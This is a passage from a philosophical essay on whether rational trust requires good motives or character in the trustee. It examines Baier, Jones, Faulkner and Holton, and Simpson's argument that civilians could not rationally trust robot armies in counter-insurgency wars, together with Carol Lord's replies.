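# Whether rational trust requires good character or good motives in the one trusted

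## What normative trust is, and what it could mean to require a good motive

Trust is an attitude that people take towards those they depend on. It makes childcare, medicine, trade and most learning possible, because nobody can do or check everything alone. It also carries a risk, because the trusted person may not do what they are trusted to do. Philosophers ask how trust differs from merely counting on something to happen, what makes a person trustworthy, and when trusting is reasonable. The current discussion in moral philosophy dates largely from a 1986 paper by Annette Baier.

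Philosophers have long disagreed about how much it matters why someone does what we trust them to do. Some hold that trust makes sense only towards someone with a good motive or a good character. Others think it is enough that the person keeps a commitment, or simply acts as expected. The strict view perhaps limits trust to little more than friends and decent strangers, while the looser views may extend it to business rivals, institutions and even machines. Part of the disagreement arises because writers use "trust" and "requires" in different senses.

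### Trusting a person to do something

In *The Value of Trust*, the philosopher Thomas Simpson (2023) illustrates trust as a three-place relation (A trusts B to do X) with the case of Aisha, who trusts Brett to pick up the children from school. Aisha is the trustor, Brett is the trustee, and the school run is what she trusts him to do. Such trust can be very narrow. A passenger may trust a bus driver to stop in the centre of town but not take financial advice from him.

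Aisha may also trust Brett with no task in mind. H. J. N. Horsburgh first distinguished this two-place trust from the three-place kind in 1960, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*. Most philosophers since have treated three-place trust as basic and supposed that trust in a person builds up from many instances of trusting them with particular tasks. Katherine Hawley, for instance, defines two-place trust as relying on someone to meet whatever commitments they may have. Paul Faulkner objects that an infant trusts its mother without any thought of a task. Jacopo Domenicucci and Richard Holton point out that hardly anyone would analyse Antony's love for Cleopatra as love for some particular thing about her, and suggest that trust resembles love in this.

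Simpson agrees that the two are distinct, and adds an argument from how people respond to being trusted. If you offer to change my tyre and I trust you to do it, the fitting response is to change the tyre, and it would be odd to respond by trusting me with yours. But if I simply trust you, the natural response is to trust me in return.

The difference affects what a trustee needs to be like. Trusting Brett to do the school run could rest on something as limited as his punctuality. Simply trusting Brett has to cover situations that neither he nor the person trusting him has thought of, so it is much harder to see what could support it apart from something general about him. Most of the literature on motives and character concerns the three-place form, where the case for requiring good character is less obvious.

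### Reliance, prediction and betrayal

Pettit (2004) defines relying on others as acting on the premise that they have a certain character or will probably behave in a certain way, with a confidence clearly above one half. On Holton's weaker definition, I rely on something happening when I plan around the supposition that it will, whatever doubts I may have. On either definition, people rely on chairs and the weather as well as on each other, and most philosophers think trust is reliance plus something else. Viehoff (2023) summarizes the leading accounts as holding that this additional element is an attitude towards the trustee: a belief in their good will, a moral or normative expectation of them, or an anticipation that they will be responsive.

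Martin Hollis distinguished two senses of the word "expect". He wanted to explain how two people can cooperate when both would benefit but each has an incentive to deviate along the way. Calculating self-interest will not keep them cooperating, and each needs to see the other as someone who can recognise a commitment. As Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy/Justice 157* summarises Hollis, I have a predictive expectation that the sun will rise, that my old alarm clock will go off and that a person of fixed habits will repeat them. When I lend someone a book, my expectation is normative. I think the borrower ought to return it and does something wrong by not returning it, whereas an alarm clock that fails to go off does nothing wrong.

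Predictive trust is an expectation about what the trustee will do. Normative trust is reliance on an agent to take one into account in how it acts. Suppose Brett drives past the school at a quarter past three every day and always offers the children a lift. If Aisha notices this and stops fetching them without telling him, she is acting on a prediction. If she asks him and he agrees, she is relying on him to give some weight to the fact that she and the children are depending on him. Whether the prediction counts as trust is partly a verbal question. Simpson regards it as mere reliance, while Faulkner accepts it as a genuine variety of trust that cannot be betrayed.

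Philip Pettit distinguishes the richer relation by interaction, in which the trustee knows that someone is counting on it and responds to that knowledge. In later work with Victoria McGeer, he says the trustor expects the trustee to treat her evident reliance as a reason. This fits the case where Brett has agreed to do the school run. It fits less well with the many people we seem to trust without their knowing it, and Baier counted such cases as trust. A pedestrian on a crossing depends on drivers who have never heard of her, and if one of them ignored the lights for fun, she would have a grievance against him. Interaction therefore looks like a feature of one central kind of normative trust, and it would take further argument to show that every kind requires it.

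Betrayal is the more widely accepted sign of trust. Baier observed that failed trust leaves us betrayed, or at least let down, while failed reliance only disappoints us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* takes this observation as a starting point for telling trust from reliance. Someone whose shelf collapses under a vase, for example, has no reason to feel betrayed by the shelf. Holton explains the contrast by the trustor's stance. On his account, to trust someone is to treat them as answerable for what they do, and so to be ready to feel resentment if they fail us and gratitude if they do not. Philosophers, following P. F. Strawson, call these feelings reactive attitudes.

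The person being trusted can also have these attitudes toward the truster. In one of Holton's examples, a shopkeeper has to decide whether to leave the till to an employee with a recent conviction for petty theft. *The Practical Rationality of Trust* adds a variation in which she hands over the till but makes it plain that she expects him to steal. The employee could well resent this even while admitting that she has grounds for it. She is relying on him in the sense that he has charge of the till, but he can tell that she has withheld her trust.

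A readiness to feel betrayed is not enough to define trust. Karen Jones objects that people sometimes fail us by accident. If a lorry hits Brett's car on the way to the school, Aisha has no reason to feel betrayed by him, so something more has to explain when the feeling is appropriate. Hawley describes a partner who relies on her to cook every evening and treats her as a responsible person, but knows that she does not want dinner to become a matter of trust between them. Some parents leave the house to their teenagers for a weekend, half expecting a party but hoping that the gesture will teach them responsibility. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust, and if the teenagers do throw a party, the parents are perhaps more likely to feel disappointed than betrayed.

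The possibility of betrayal also doesn't show, by itself, that trust involves a good motive. Brett betrays Aisha if he leaves the children at the gate because he can't be bothered. He takes her into account if he turns up out of affection for her, but he also seems to do so if he turns up a little grudgingly because he said he would. Much of the dispute is about how much more than being taken into account a trustor is entitled to ask for.

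### Competence, motive and character

Brett's competence to do the school run, his willingness to do it, and his motive are easy to confuse. To be competent, he has to be able to drive, know which gate the children use, and notice if one of them is missing. Jones counts moral skills as part of competence when the task requires them, since someone who has no idea what honesty involves cannot be relied on for honest advice. Brett also has to be willing, and his motive is whatever makes him willing on the day. It might be fondness for Aisha, the hope of a favour in return, a dislike of looking unreliable, or the thought that he promised.

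Good character is more than a motive. In Simpson's minimal sense, a person of good character has a stable disposition to find certain things valuable and the competence to act sensibly on it. A selfish man may fetch the children one afternoon out of passing sympathy, which is a good motive without much character behind it. Good character does not guarantee that the children get home, since a kind and conscientious man may have no sense of time. But it can give him reasons to act in situations that the original agreement did not cover. If Brett cares about the welfare of children, he has a reason to leave work early when the school rings to say that one child is ill, although nobody mentioned illness when he agreed to help. If he only wants the favour returned, he may or may not see this as part of the deal.

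An account of trust can exclude some motives without requiring a good one. When Simpson considers trust purely as a way of getting things done, he thinks we should look for a thin kind of trustworthiness, in which the trustee does what we trust them to do but need not do it from virtue or for any other particular reason. Yet he does not conclude that trust is compatible with every motive. He takes the root idea of trust to be reliance on other people's free cooperation, and people who are threatened, deceived or manipulated into acting do not cooperate freely. So if Aisha were blackmailing Brett into doing the school run, she would not be trusting him, even if he were always on time. If he did it for the favour, this thin notion would give no reason to deny that she trusted him.

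### What makes trust rational

The most obvious support for Aisha's trust is evidence that Brett will do what she trusts him to do. He has done so before, her friends speak well of him, and he seems to like the children. Russell Hardin describes the rational trustor as roughly estimating whether the other person will prove trustworthy and correcting that estimate as new evidence arrives. Philosophers call this kind of rationality truth-directed because it depends on whether the trustor has good reason to think something true. Some add that she must be able to give her reasons. Others think it is enough that a reliable process produced her trust, even if she could not say what the process was.

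People can also have practical reasons to trust, which concern the good that trusting would do. A patient in an emergency room may have no evidence about the physicians, but trusting them helps her stay calm when she has little control. A sister may trust her brother because their relationship could not survive suspicion. Simpson connects the two kinds of reason, evidential and practical, to two ways in which trust is valuable. Trust increases what a person can achieve, but only if she chooses people who are in fact trustworthy, and she needs evidence to do that. Trust also expresses respect. If I ask you the way to the station, thank you, and then ask the person next to you the same question, I have insulted you, whatever evidence I have about your sense of direction.

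The two can conflict. In Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*, which Simpson discusses, Bishop Myriel gives his silver candlesticks to Jean Valjean, a former convict who has just robbed him, and tells him to become an honest man. Myriel's evidence plainly suggests that Valjean won't. Simpson nonetheless describes the gift as an act of trust that goes beyond what anyone could expect of Myriel.

Pamela Hieronymi denies that practical reasons can support trust in the full sense. She argues that the usefulness of trusting someone has no bearing on whether that person is trustworthy. Trust adopted for its benefits is therefore less than full trust, and a trustee who learns of it may fairly complain. McGeer replies that a trustor's hope can move people to live up to it. Where this is likely, as it turned out to be with Valjean, even hopeful trust has some truth-directed support. This reply has some merit,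 but it makes the rationality of such trust depend on how the particular trustee tends to respond, and a trustor would want evidence about that too.

Gathering evidence about someone can be incompatible with trusting him. If Aisha followed Brett's car every afternoon to make sure that he went to the school, it would be strange to say that she still trusted him. Some precautions are compatible with trust. A parent who lends a teenager the car and buys extra insurance has not withdrawn her trust. An account of rational trust has to allow for evidence that the trustor already has, or comes across in the ordinary way, without requiring her to check up on the person she trusts.

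None of this shows that rational trust requires a good motive, for two reasons. First, evidence that Brett will turn up doesn't by itself show why he will, since a long record of punctuality is compatible with almost any motive. Second, if practical reasons are sometimes enough to make trust rational, then some rational trust rests on no evidence about the trustee's motives.

### Four claims in one sentence

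"Trust requires a good motive in the trustee" can express any of the following claims:

- The concept claim: an attitude counts as trust only if the trustor ascribes a good motive to the trustee.
- The evidence claim: trust is rational only if the trustor has evidence of a good motive.
- The success claim: trust is well placed only if the trustee really has a good motive.
- The prevalence claim: trust most often, or in its most important forms, rests on a good motive.

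Each of these claims has a counterpart about good character, which requires more, because a person can act well on a single occasion without being disposed to. Baier's view that trusting someone means relying on their good will is a version of the concept claim. The difference between the evidence claim and the success claim follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's distinction between justified trust, which is rational given the trustor's evidence, and well-grounded trust, which is placed in someone who is in fact trustworthy.

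The school run can show how these claims differ. Suppose Brett has brought the children home every Tuesday for two years. Aisha believes that he does it out of kindness, and she has good evidence, since he is warm with the children and other parents say the same of him. In fact he does it because Aisha sits on the committee that will decide his promotion, and he means to stop once it has voted. Aisha ascribes a good motive to him, so the concept claim gives no reason to deny that she trusts him. Her trust also meets the evidence claim's requirement. But it is misplaced according to the success claim, even though the children have arrived home safely a hundred times.

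Suppose Aisha finds out why Brett fetches her children, but keeps the arrangement going because the vote is a year away. If he left the children at the gate one Tuesday, she would still be angry and feel wronged, because he agreed to fetch them. According to the concept claim, she has stopped trusting Brett and now merely relies on him. Someone who rejects that claim can answer that she still trusts him to do this one thing for this one year, and that her trust is more rational than before because she now knows why he does it. Her readiness to feel betrayed favours this answer, though a defender of the concept claim could say that she would resent the broken agreement, and that people can resent broken agreements without having trusted anyone.

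If Brett had been kind all along, and Aisha had been a newcomer who handed over the children because she liked his face, the result would be reversed. She would correctly ascribe a good motive to him, but only by luck, because she would lack the evidence.

The first three claims partly support one another. If trusting Brett includes believing that he means well, and if beliefs need evidence, then rational trust needs evidence that he means well, and the trust includes a false belief if he does not. But both conditions can be disputed. Jones's early account explains trust in terms of optimism about the other's good will, and she does not think this optimism has to be a belief. Anyone who thinks practical reasons can justify trust will also resist the claim that rational trust needs evidence. One can also accept the evidence claim without the concept claim, and think that people can trust without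 considering motives but are foolish to do so.

No single case could refute the prevalence claim, unlike the others. Aisha's arrangement with the ambitious Brett may be rational, well-placed trust while most parents still depend on the decency of their friends. Testing whether trust *most often* rests on a good motive would require knowing a good deal about how people in fact trust one another. To test whether its *most important* forms do, we would first need a standard of importance, which counting cases will not provide. Simpson's claim about good character is a prevalence claim, and he allows that self-interest, affection or a sense of obligation can also make a person trustworthy.

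## Simpson's argument that rational trust looks to good character

Simpson made his claim about good character in 2011, in a paper on robots, trust and war. He asked whether a government could send autonomous robots to fight in place of human soldiers. Politicians have an obvious reason to like the idea, since losing a robot leaves no family grieving. But Simpson argued that an army of robots would lose the wars that states now tend to fight, because people in the war zone would have no good reason to trust it. He had some experience of such wars. According to the University of Oxford's *Tom Simpson* page, he spent five years as an officer in the Royal Marines and served in Northern Ireland, Baghdad and Helmand.

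Simpson's objection concerns whether robots would succeed, and he does not think using them is always wrong. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) argue that killer robots are morally permissible within just war theory, the tradition that sets conditions on when and how states may fight.

### From counter-insurgency to character

In a counter-insurgency war, fighters with few resources hide among civilians and attack by surprise. A better-armed force cannot use its weapons against people it cannot find, so it depends on what the civilians are willing to do for it. Carol Lord, who published a reply to Simpson in 2019, reports his argument in roughly these steps:

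1. A force fighting insurgents succeeds only if it wins the trust of the civilian population.
2. The trust it needs is normative trust, and this trust has to be rational.
3. Someone who trusts rationally normally looks for good evidence that the trustee has the right attitude.
4. In the most important and wide-ranging forms of trust, the trustor expects the trustee to act from a motive based on good character.
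5. Robots cannot act from such a motive.
6. So civilians could not rationally trust an army made up mainly of robots, and such an army would fail.

The claim that an army needs civilians' trust comes from the military doctrine of winning "hearts and minds". Lord grants it for the sake of argument, but cites Robert Egnell, who examined operations in Afghanistan and complained of a "staggering lack of empirical evidence" for the approach at the strategic level. If Egnell is right, an army of robots might win without civilians' trust, though Simpson could still be right that trusting it would be irrational.

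Simpson's argument concerns only rational trust, so it does not by itself show that villagers would refuse to trust robots. A commander wants villagers to trust his patrols, and he may care little whether they have good reason to. If villagers readily trusted robots for bad reasons, the robots could still win them over. Lord points out that Simpson's case rests on claims about how civilians would perceive robots. To conclude that nobody would trust robots because doing so would be irrational, Simpson has to assume that people whose lives are at risk mostly follow the evidence. This seems a fair assumption about a farmer who has watched a patrol for months, but a less safe one about people who are frightened and have nobody else to turn to.

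Simpson argued in 2011 that trust needs evidence because trusting is a decision about what to do, and we judge such decisions mainly by the standards of practical rationality. Suppose a farmer knows where insurgents have buried a bomb. If he tells a patrol and the soldiers let slip that he told them, the insurgents may kill him. He would be foolish to tell the soldiers without some evidence about what kind of people they are.

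In the fifth step, Simpson holds that robots follow rules, and that following rules leads to perverse results which we would call failures of judgement in a person. Suppose a robot's rules tell it to fire on anyone who shoots near a checkpoint, and a wedding party comes down the road firing into the air. A soldier with ordinary good sense would recognise the celebration and wait. Simpson adds that if robots ever acquired motives of their own, people would begin to care about them, and sending them to war instead of human soldiers would no longer have a moral advantage.

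Lord draws four conditions for rational normative trust from Simpson's account. To trust the patrol in this way, the farmer has to believe that it is competent, which here includes being able to defeat the insurgents. He has to believe that it can affect what happens to him and is free to choose how it acts, since otherwise it might fail him but could not betray him. He has to expect it to take him into account, and to have suitable evidence for this. He also has to care whether it does as he expects, so that he would feel betrayed if it did not.

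Only the expectation of being taken into account involves good character, and Lord reports that the evidence for it *most commonly* concerns character. Someone who doubted that robots can be trusted could also appeal to the condition about freedom. A machine that merely executes its rules arguably never chooses how to treat the farmer, in which case he cannot trust it in Simpson's sense, whatever we say about character.

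### What character adds to an agreement

Good character is an appealing basis for trust because nobody can list in advance everything they want a trustee to do. The farmer wants the patrol to protect the village, which might mean holding its fire at a wedding, driving a sick child to a hospital, or keeping quiet about who gave it information. He could not have written these things into an agreement, just as Aisha did not think to tell Brett what to do if the school rang about an ill child.

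More rules would help only up to a point. The army could add an exception for weddings, but somebody would then have to think of funerals, hunters and boys with toy guns. A soldier who thinks it important that civilians stay alive does not need a list of exceptions, as long as he can recognise a wedding when he sees one. This is why it matters that Simpson's definition of character includes competence.

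Lord agrees that character offers assurance where nobody can specify beforehand what the trustee should do, and that we would usually want such assurance. But she replies that we often do without it and trust people on narrower grounds.

Character may also make a trustee's behaviour more stable. In *The Value of Trust*, Simpson compares trusting people with controlling them by threats, deceit or manipulation. Someone deceived into cooperating stops when she discovers the deceit. Threats work only while there are people to carry them out, and guards cost money and produce nothing. Someone who accepts trust and takes it as a reason to do what the other person is counting on will keep doing it through many more changes of circumstance.

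This shows why trust can be better than coercion, but not why it should rest on character rather than self-interest. A shopkeeper who wants her customers to come back does not need a guard watching her either. Character matters when self-interest no longer gives someone a reason to be trustworthy. If the patrol is leaving the district for good next week, it has little to gain from the farmer's good opinion, and he may be about to tell it something that could get him killed. A soldier who cares what happens to the farmer still has a reason to protect him. Simpson made a general case of this kind in 2013, arguing against Hardin that self-interest cannot explain many socially important forms of trustworthiness.

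### How much Simpson claims

In the 2011 paper, Simpson limits his claim about good character to the most important and wide-ranging forms of trust, and he leaves room for self-interest, affection and a sense of obligation as other grounds. He also explicitly denies claiming that trust is *always* irrational without good evidence of trustworthiness. So he does not assert that a trustor must by definition ascribe a good character to the trustee, or that she must always have evidence of one.

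But this weaker claim does not by itself support the conclusion about robots. Even if most important trust looks to character and robots have none, it could still be rational to trust them on some other ground, just as someone without a car may still be able to get to work in a town where most commuters drive. Simpson needs another premise, and there are two plausible candidates.

One is that the trust civilians place in an army is the kind that looks to character. This has some plausibility, since the farmer's dependence on the patrol is open-ended, he could lose his life, and the soldiers may have little lasting interest in him. But whether he needs this kind of trust depends on what he wants from them. If he only wants them to keep the road open and stay out of his fields, he may be able to trust them to do so without any view about their characters.

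The other candidate is that robots also lack the alternative grounds. Lord quotes Simpson as saying that we most commonly expect trustees to "have good character such that they act from a motive". A robot could fall short of this because it has no *good* motives or because it has no motives at all. If it has none at all, it has no interest in a continuing relationship, no love for anyone and no sense of owing anything, so none of the alternatives Simpson lists is available. This repairs the argument, but the argument no longer depends on good character. It would allow civilians to trust a selfish mercenary, since he has motives. Lord therefore has to dispute, and does dispute, whether trust needs motives at all.

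"Wide-ranging" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a form of trust is common, or that it covers a wide range of things the trustee might do. Lord takes Simpson to mean that trust in good character is the most common kind, and argues that it is probably rarer than he thinks because it requires so much of both people. If he meant that such trust covers a wider range of actions, its rarity would not refute his claim. A person may trust only three or four people in this way and depend on them for most of what matters to her. Lord allows that trust based on good character may be the most important kind even if it is not the most common.

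Lord presses Simpson harder on what he means by "good". His definition mentions certain things the trustee values, and he says only that people largely agree that some of these are valuable. She argues that if almost any stable set of values will do, a robot might already qualify, because engineers can program it with a few priorities that it can act on sensibly in most circumstances. If the definition instead requires values that matter to the people doing the trusting, it excludes a machine with arbitrary priorities. But it also excludes many foreign soldiers, and civilians have to find out what the soldiers they meet value.

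Simpson could answer that his definition states only a minimum, and that good character includes more than he has spelled out. But the argument about robots then depends on what else good character includes, which might be understanding why something matters or caring about it for its own sake. Without some such addition, the claim that robots cannot have good character seems true only of the robots of 2011.

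### Whether expendable soldiers show weak commitment

Simpson's second argument concerns the government that sends the robots. A government that sends its own citizens to fight makes a heavy sacrifice that everyone can see. A government that sends robots avoids most of this moral burden, so it can enter the war more easily. It can also leave more easily, because it has less at stake. Civilians who notice this have reason to doubt that it will see the conflict through.

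Their doubt matters because helping one side is dangerous. If the farmer reports the bomb and the army goes home a month later, he is left alone with the insurgents. Before he speaks, he would like to see that the government has something to lose by abandoning him. The soldiers' lives it has put at risk are evidence of this, partly because no government gives them up lightly. Robots appeal to the government because they spare those lives, but for the same reason they don't give the farmer this evidence.

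Lord replies, first, that civilians might not be able to tell robots from people. Robot soldiers might be heavily armoured, or might one day look and behave like human beings, and a deployment that civilians cannot recognise sends them no special signal. This does not seem a promising way to win trust, because the government would be concealing what the farmer wants to know, and he would have good reason to feel betrayed when he found out that the soldiers were robots. Simpson later observed that people who trust each other can rely on each other openly, whereas deceit works only while it stays hidden.

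Her other replies are better. A government often abandons a war because voters at home will not accept more deaths. If robots do the fighting, this pressure is weaker, and civilians could take the robots as a sign that the government can stay for years. Robots might also do some parts of the job better than human soldiers, and civilians who believed this might conclude that a government that kept its robots at home cared little about protecting them.

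Both sides can be partly right, because sending robots makes it easier for a government to stay in the war and also easier to leave. Robots should reassure the farmer if he thinks governments leave when their losses grow too large, but worry him if he thinks they stay mainly because they have already sacrificed too much to admit defeat. He would probably learn more from history, and from what this government has done elsewhere, than from the robots. Lord similarly calls the interpretation of the signal speculative and says that only empirical work could settle it. She mentions a survey by Don Ferrin that found as many as fifty factors that determine levels of trust or vary with them, including reputation, past dealings and how openly the parties communicate. Familiarity with robots might well be another.

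So Simpson has identified a way robots could damage trust in a government, but has not shown that they generally would. He still drew some moral comfort from the argument. The just war tradition allows war only as a last resort, and the prospect of losing soldiers gives governments a reason to treat it as one. They keep that reason if robots cannot win.

The argument about commitment also leaves out good character. The farmer wants to know whether the government will stay, and a government that has risked a great deal may stay out of pride, fear of the voters or concern for its reputation, none of which is a mark of good character. Whatever the government's motive, the farmer has evidence of its commitment, and this may be enough for him. In this part of his example, Simpson describes a kind of trust that people can reasonably base on what the trustee stands to lose.

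### Character in "Trust: A Philosophical Study"

In *The Value of Trust*, the opening chapter of his 2023 book *Trust: A Philosophical Study*, Simpson no longer looks for a single attitude that counts as trust. A husband who says he will trust his wife and not be jealous is talking about his feelings, while a patrol that trusts its scout to spot an ambush shows its trust by following him. People also trust a friend *with* a pet tortoise, or trust someone *as* an electrician. Simpson thinks these uses of "trust" are related, unlike the uses of "bank" for rivers and for money, and that they grew out of the root idea of relying on others' free cooperation.

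If trust takes several forms, probably not all of them require good character. Simpson gives the example of ruthless business rivals who agree to fix prices. One of them has to raise her prices first, trusting the others to follow and not to steal her customers. They do not like each other, and the agreement is hardly honourable. She trusts them because she has good reasons to believe they will do their part, and Simpson accepts this as a case of trust.

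Simpson's main claim in the book is that trust should normally be *evidence-constrained*, meaning that the trustor's reasons for believing the trustee to be trustworthy should determine whether she trusts. By "normally" he means three things. First, our practices of trusting and distrusting serve to direct trust towards trustworthy people, partly by inducing people to be trustworthy. Second, because these practices persist, it is reasonable to respond to an invitation to trust by starting from trust, unless there is some reason against it. Third, in societies where people generally keep their commitments, experience seldom gives anyone reason to abandon this default. The main exception he allows is trust that helps to repair a relationship after a betrayal.

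Evidence matters most when the trustor has an overriding concern for the outcome. In *On the normality of trust*, a review of the book, Pozzi (2024) praises Simpson for showing that trust of this kind is still trust. Such trust does not require Aisha to follow Brett's car, because a trustor only has to consider the evidence she has when she decides.

This is awkward for the 2011 paper, because the farmer surely has an overriding concern for the outcome. According to the book, when outcomes are what matter, only the thin kind of trustworthiness is needed, which requires the trustee to cooperate freely but not from any particular motive. By this standard the farmer needs evidence that the soldiers will keep their word to him, not that they have good characters. One could still deny that he can trust a robot, but only on the grounds that robots are unreliable or that their cooperation is not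 free.

Simpson still gives character a role, because he treats trustworthiness as a virtue, which Pozzi summarises as a stable attitude of recognising one's commitments and acting on them. A person with this virtue keeps her word because she gave it, not out of prudence. Simpson thinks this virtue has two practical advantages over self-interest. It continues to motivate people when their interests change, and where it is widespread, others can reasonably trust on less evidence.

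This virtue is narrower than good character as the 2011 paper described it. A man may scrupulously keep every promise and be indifferent to anyone he has promised nothing. He would be safe to lend money to, but perhaps not to rely on in an unforeseen emergency. If trustworthiness is only a matter of keeping commitments, it lacks part of the advantage that made good character attractive. Simpson could recover some of that advantage by arguing that a commitment to protect a village includes much that nobody mentions, though the trustee then needs good judgement to see what it includes.

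According to the published summary of the book, norms of trustworthiness explain how trust can follow the evidence even though we often simply take people at their word. Simpson calls such a norm embedded when most people comply with it and the pressures that support compliance at least balance those that would erode it. A traveller who asks for directions in a town where people generally tell the truth has no evidence about the particular stranger he asks. But the stranger's answer is itself evidence, because people in that town who answer such questions usually mean to be truthful.

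A norm can have this effect even if not everyone has good character. One resident tells the traveller the truth because she thinks it wrong to mislead him, and another because he would be embarrassed to be caught lying. The traveller reaches the station either way. But Simpson thinks embarrassment is insufficient for society as a whole. He regards egoism as perhaps the most dangerous threat to a culture of trust, since a consistent egoist denies that the norms have any authority over her. If everyone reasoned like this, people would keep their word only when breaking it would harm their own interests, and a stranger's word would be much weaker evidence.

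Some of Simpson's evidence for the value of trust comes from surveys on whether "most people can be trusted". He cites a large body of research in which people who agree report better health and greater happiness, and trusting societies have more economic growth and less corruption. These findings are mostly correlations, and health or good government may produce trust as well as result from it. They also do not show why people in trusting societies behave well, because the results would look much the same whether those people were virtuous or merely afraid of what others would say.

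On balance, the book weakens the claim that each act of trust requires good character in the person trusted. A person can rationally trust a stranger because of the norms they live under, or a rival because of the rival's interests, without evidence of virtue in either. The book gives more support to the claim that a society in which people can usually trust one another needs many members who keep their commitments because they think they should. This claim is more plausible than a strict requirement on every trustee, but it is harder to test, because a norm can make people with different motives behave the same way.

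Reviewers have raised difficulties about both the norms and the evidence. Pozzi objects that Simpson pays too little attention to distrust and tends to treat trustors as if they all had the same social position. Others may not normally keep their commitments to people who face structural inequality, so starting from trust could be a mistake for these people even in a society where most people have good reason to trust each other. Simpson does say that norms of trustworthiness vary between cultures and subcultures, but this does not fully answer the objection, because two people in the same town may be treated very differently under the same norm. Similarly, the farmer may have every reason to trust his neighbours' word but very little reason to trust the word of a foreign army, however well its soldiers keep their promises to one another.

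Another reviewer, writing in 2025, was unsure what Simpson means by trust that goes beyond the evidence. It could be trust given before looking for evidence, trust given on too little evidence, or trust that ignores the evidence. Simpson's opening chapter gives part of an answer by distinguishing the two forms of trust by the reasons they respond to. Trust goes beyond the evidence when the trustor's reasons mainly concern her relationship with the trustee, however much evidence she has. The reviewer also asked how much evidence is enough, which is harder to answer. A month of good conduct might justify the farmer in letting the patrol use his well, but it is much less clear whether it would justify him in telling the soldiers where the bomb is.

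## Good will as a condition of trust, and the counterexamples

Simpson's price-fixing rivals trust one another to raise their prices, though they neither like nor admire one another. Many philosophers would say that the rivals merely rely on one another, because trusting someone partly means expecting them to have a certain kind of motive. If they are right, the concept claim is true, and Aisha cannot trust a man whose motives she thinks are bad, however punctual he is. But philosophers who hold this view disagree about which motive that is.

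### Baier on good will

Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust*, imagines a shop where someone has deliberately poisoned some of the food. Customers with nowhere else to go may keep buying there, counting on new security guards to deter further poisoning. They no longer trust their neighbours, but they rely on their neighbours' fear of the guards. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed but not let down. A blackmailer relies on his victim's fear, and a comedian on the audience's reactions, but neither needs to trust anyone.

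In all these cases people predict how others will behave, so successful prediction cannot be what trust adds to reliance. Baier argues that a trustor relies on the other person's good will towards her. This rules out habit, fear, anger and any other motive that is compatible with ill will or has nothing to do with the trustor. It also helps explain why failures of trust hurt in a particular way. If Kant oversleeps, his neighbours learn that his habits are less regular than they thought, whereas if a friend lets me down, I may learn that he cares less about me than I thought.

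The good will can be slight. Baier counts it as trust when soldiers put out a white flag and expect their enemies not to shoot, or when someone alone in the library stacks assumes the other people there are looking for books. Her first approximation defines trust as accepting vulnerability to another person's possible but unexpected ill will, or lack of good will. Trust can also be mixed with other kinds of reliance. A customer may rely on a shopkeeper to guard against poisoners for the sake of profit, and also trust him to want his customers unharmed, at least as long as this costs him nothing.

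The white flag is an awkward example for her, because an enemy who holds his fire may hate the men in front of him and still respect the rules of war. If respect for those rules counts as good will, then good will can be very different from favourable concern for the trustor.

Meaning well is also not enough to make someone a good trustee. In one of Baier's examples, a babysitter decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts to paint it. In another, a stranger in the library seizes a reader from behind, hoping to teach her to be more careful. Both have good will, but nobody trusted them to do these things. Simpson infers that good will, as Baier understands it, includes knowing how to express it appropriately, and so involves respecting a norm as well as having a feeling.

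### Rival motives

Karen Jones defended a version of Baier's view in 1996, but noticed that good will does not explain why trust is sometimes unwelcome. If a colleague I hardly know starts to treat me as his confidant, I mind that he is counting on me, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains her point. I am unlikely to mind that he thinks me kind. So Jones defined trust as optimism about another person's good will and competence, together with an expectation that this person will be moved directly and favourably by the thought that someone is counting on her. On this account, the thought of the trustor's dependence prompts the trustee to act, and good will is in the background.

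Jones wrote that optimism, in her sense, restricts the inferences a trustor draws about what someone is likely to do, according to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. When a friend is late, someone who trusts her thinks of the traffic, while someone who distrusts her concludes that she doesn't care about other people's feelings. The optimism can rest on traits such as benevolence, honesty and conscientiousness. In public places, where the risk is usually low, it may be enough to think that the people around us mean no harm.

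Carolyn McLeod thought "good will" was too easily confused with kindly feeling. Patients trust doctors to tell them how ill they are, and a doctor with too much kindly feeling may be reluctant to do so. McLeod proposed that we instead expect *moral integrity* from the people we trust, meaning that they do what they believe is morally right. This explains how we can trust strangers, since I can suppose that a stranger is committed to common decency without supposing that she cares about me in particular. It also gives us a reason to feel betrayed when a trustee fails us, because the failure seems to be a moral one. Since a fanatic may also have integrity, McLeod added that the trustee's moral outlook must be similar enough to the trustor's for her to count on him.

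Lawrence Becker looked at motives for a different reason. He argued that if I believe people and rely on them exactly as far as the evidence supports, it is hard to see what trust adds. Trust would be another name for either sound calculation or gullibility. He concluded that trust is a disposition to believe what others say, to rely on them, and to feel secure about their motives. He lists these motives as benevolence, conscientiousness and a commitment to justice in the form of reciprocity. Simpson thinks the longer list makes explicit what Baier only implied, that a trustee may act from duty or fairness as well as from affection. Since the disposition need not depend on beliefs about whether anyone deserves it, Becker's list describes what a trustful person feels secure about, not a test she applies to each trustee.

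The motive Paul Faulkner describes is the narrowest. He thinks that in the kind of trust that can be betrayed, the trustor expects her own dependence to move the trustee. His *The Practical Rationality of Trust* gives the example of two people who arrange to meet for a drink near where one of them works. The other is about to give up waiting when his friend appears, but only because he happens to be passing on his way home. When the man who waited learns this, he will resent it more than he resented the lateness, since he thinks his friend should have come because he was waiting.

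This expectation is not a prediction. Faulkner changes the example so that the two are going through a messy divorce and the man waiting has no confidence that the woman will come. Faulkner thinks he can still trust her to come, as long as he does not positively believe that she won't, because he can still hold her to treating his waiting as a reason to come. She does not need to like him, either. Faulkner in effect keeps Jones's second condition and drops the requirement of good will.

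The example of the drink is good evidence that trustors sometimes care about motives as well as results, but weaker evidence for the particular motive Faulkner proposes. The friend who was only passing ignored the arrangement. If he had come because he never misses an appointment, with no thought of anyone standing in the cold, we would probably have little to resent. So the case may show only that we want people to keep their appointments on purpose.

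### The confidence trickster

Richard Holton used the example of a confidence trickster to show that relying on someone's good will is not sufficient for trusting them. Suppose a man with a full wallet tells a stranger at a station that he has been robbed and needs the fare home. He has chosen her because she looks kind, and he is relying on her good will, but he does not trust her.

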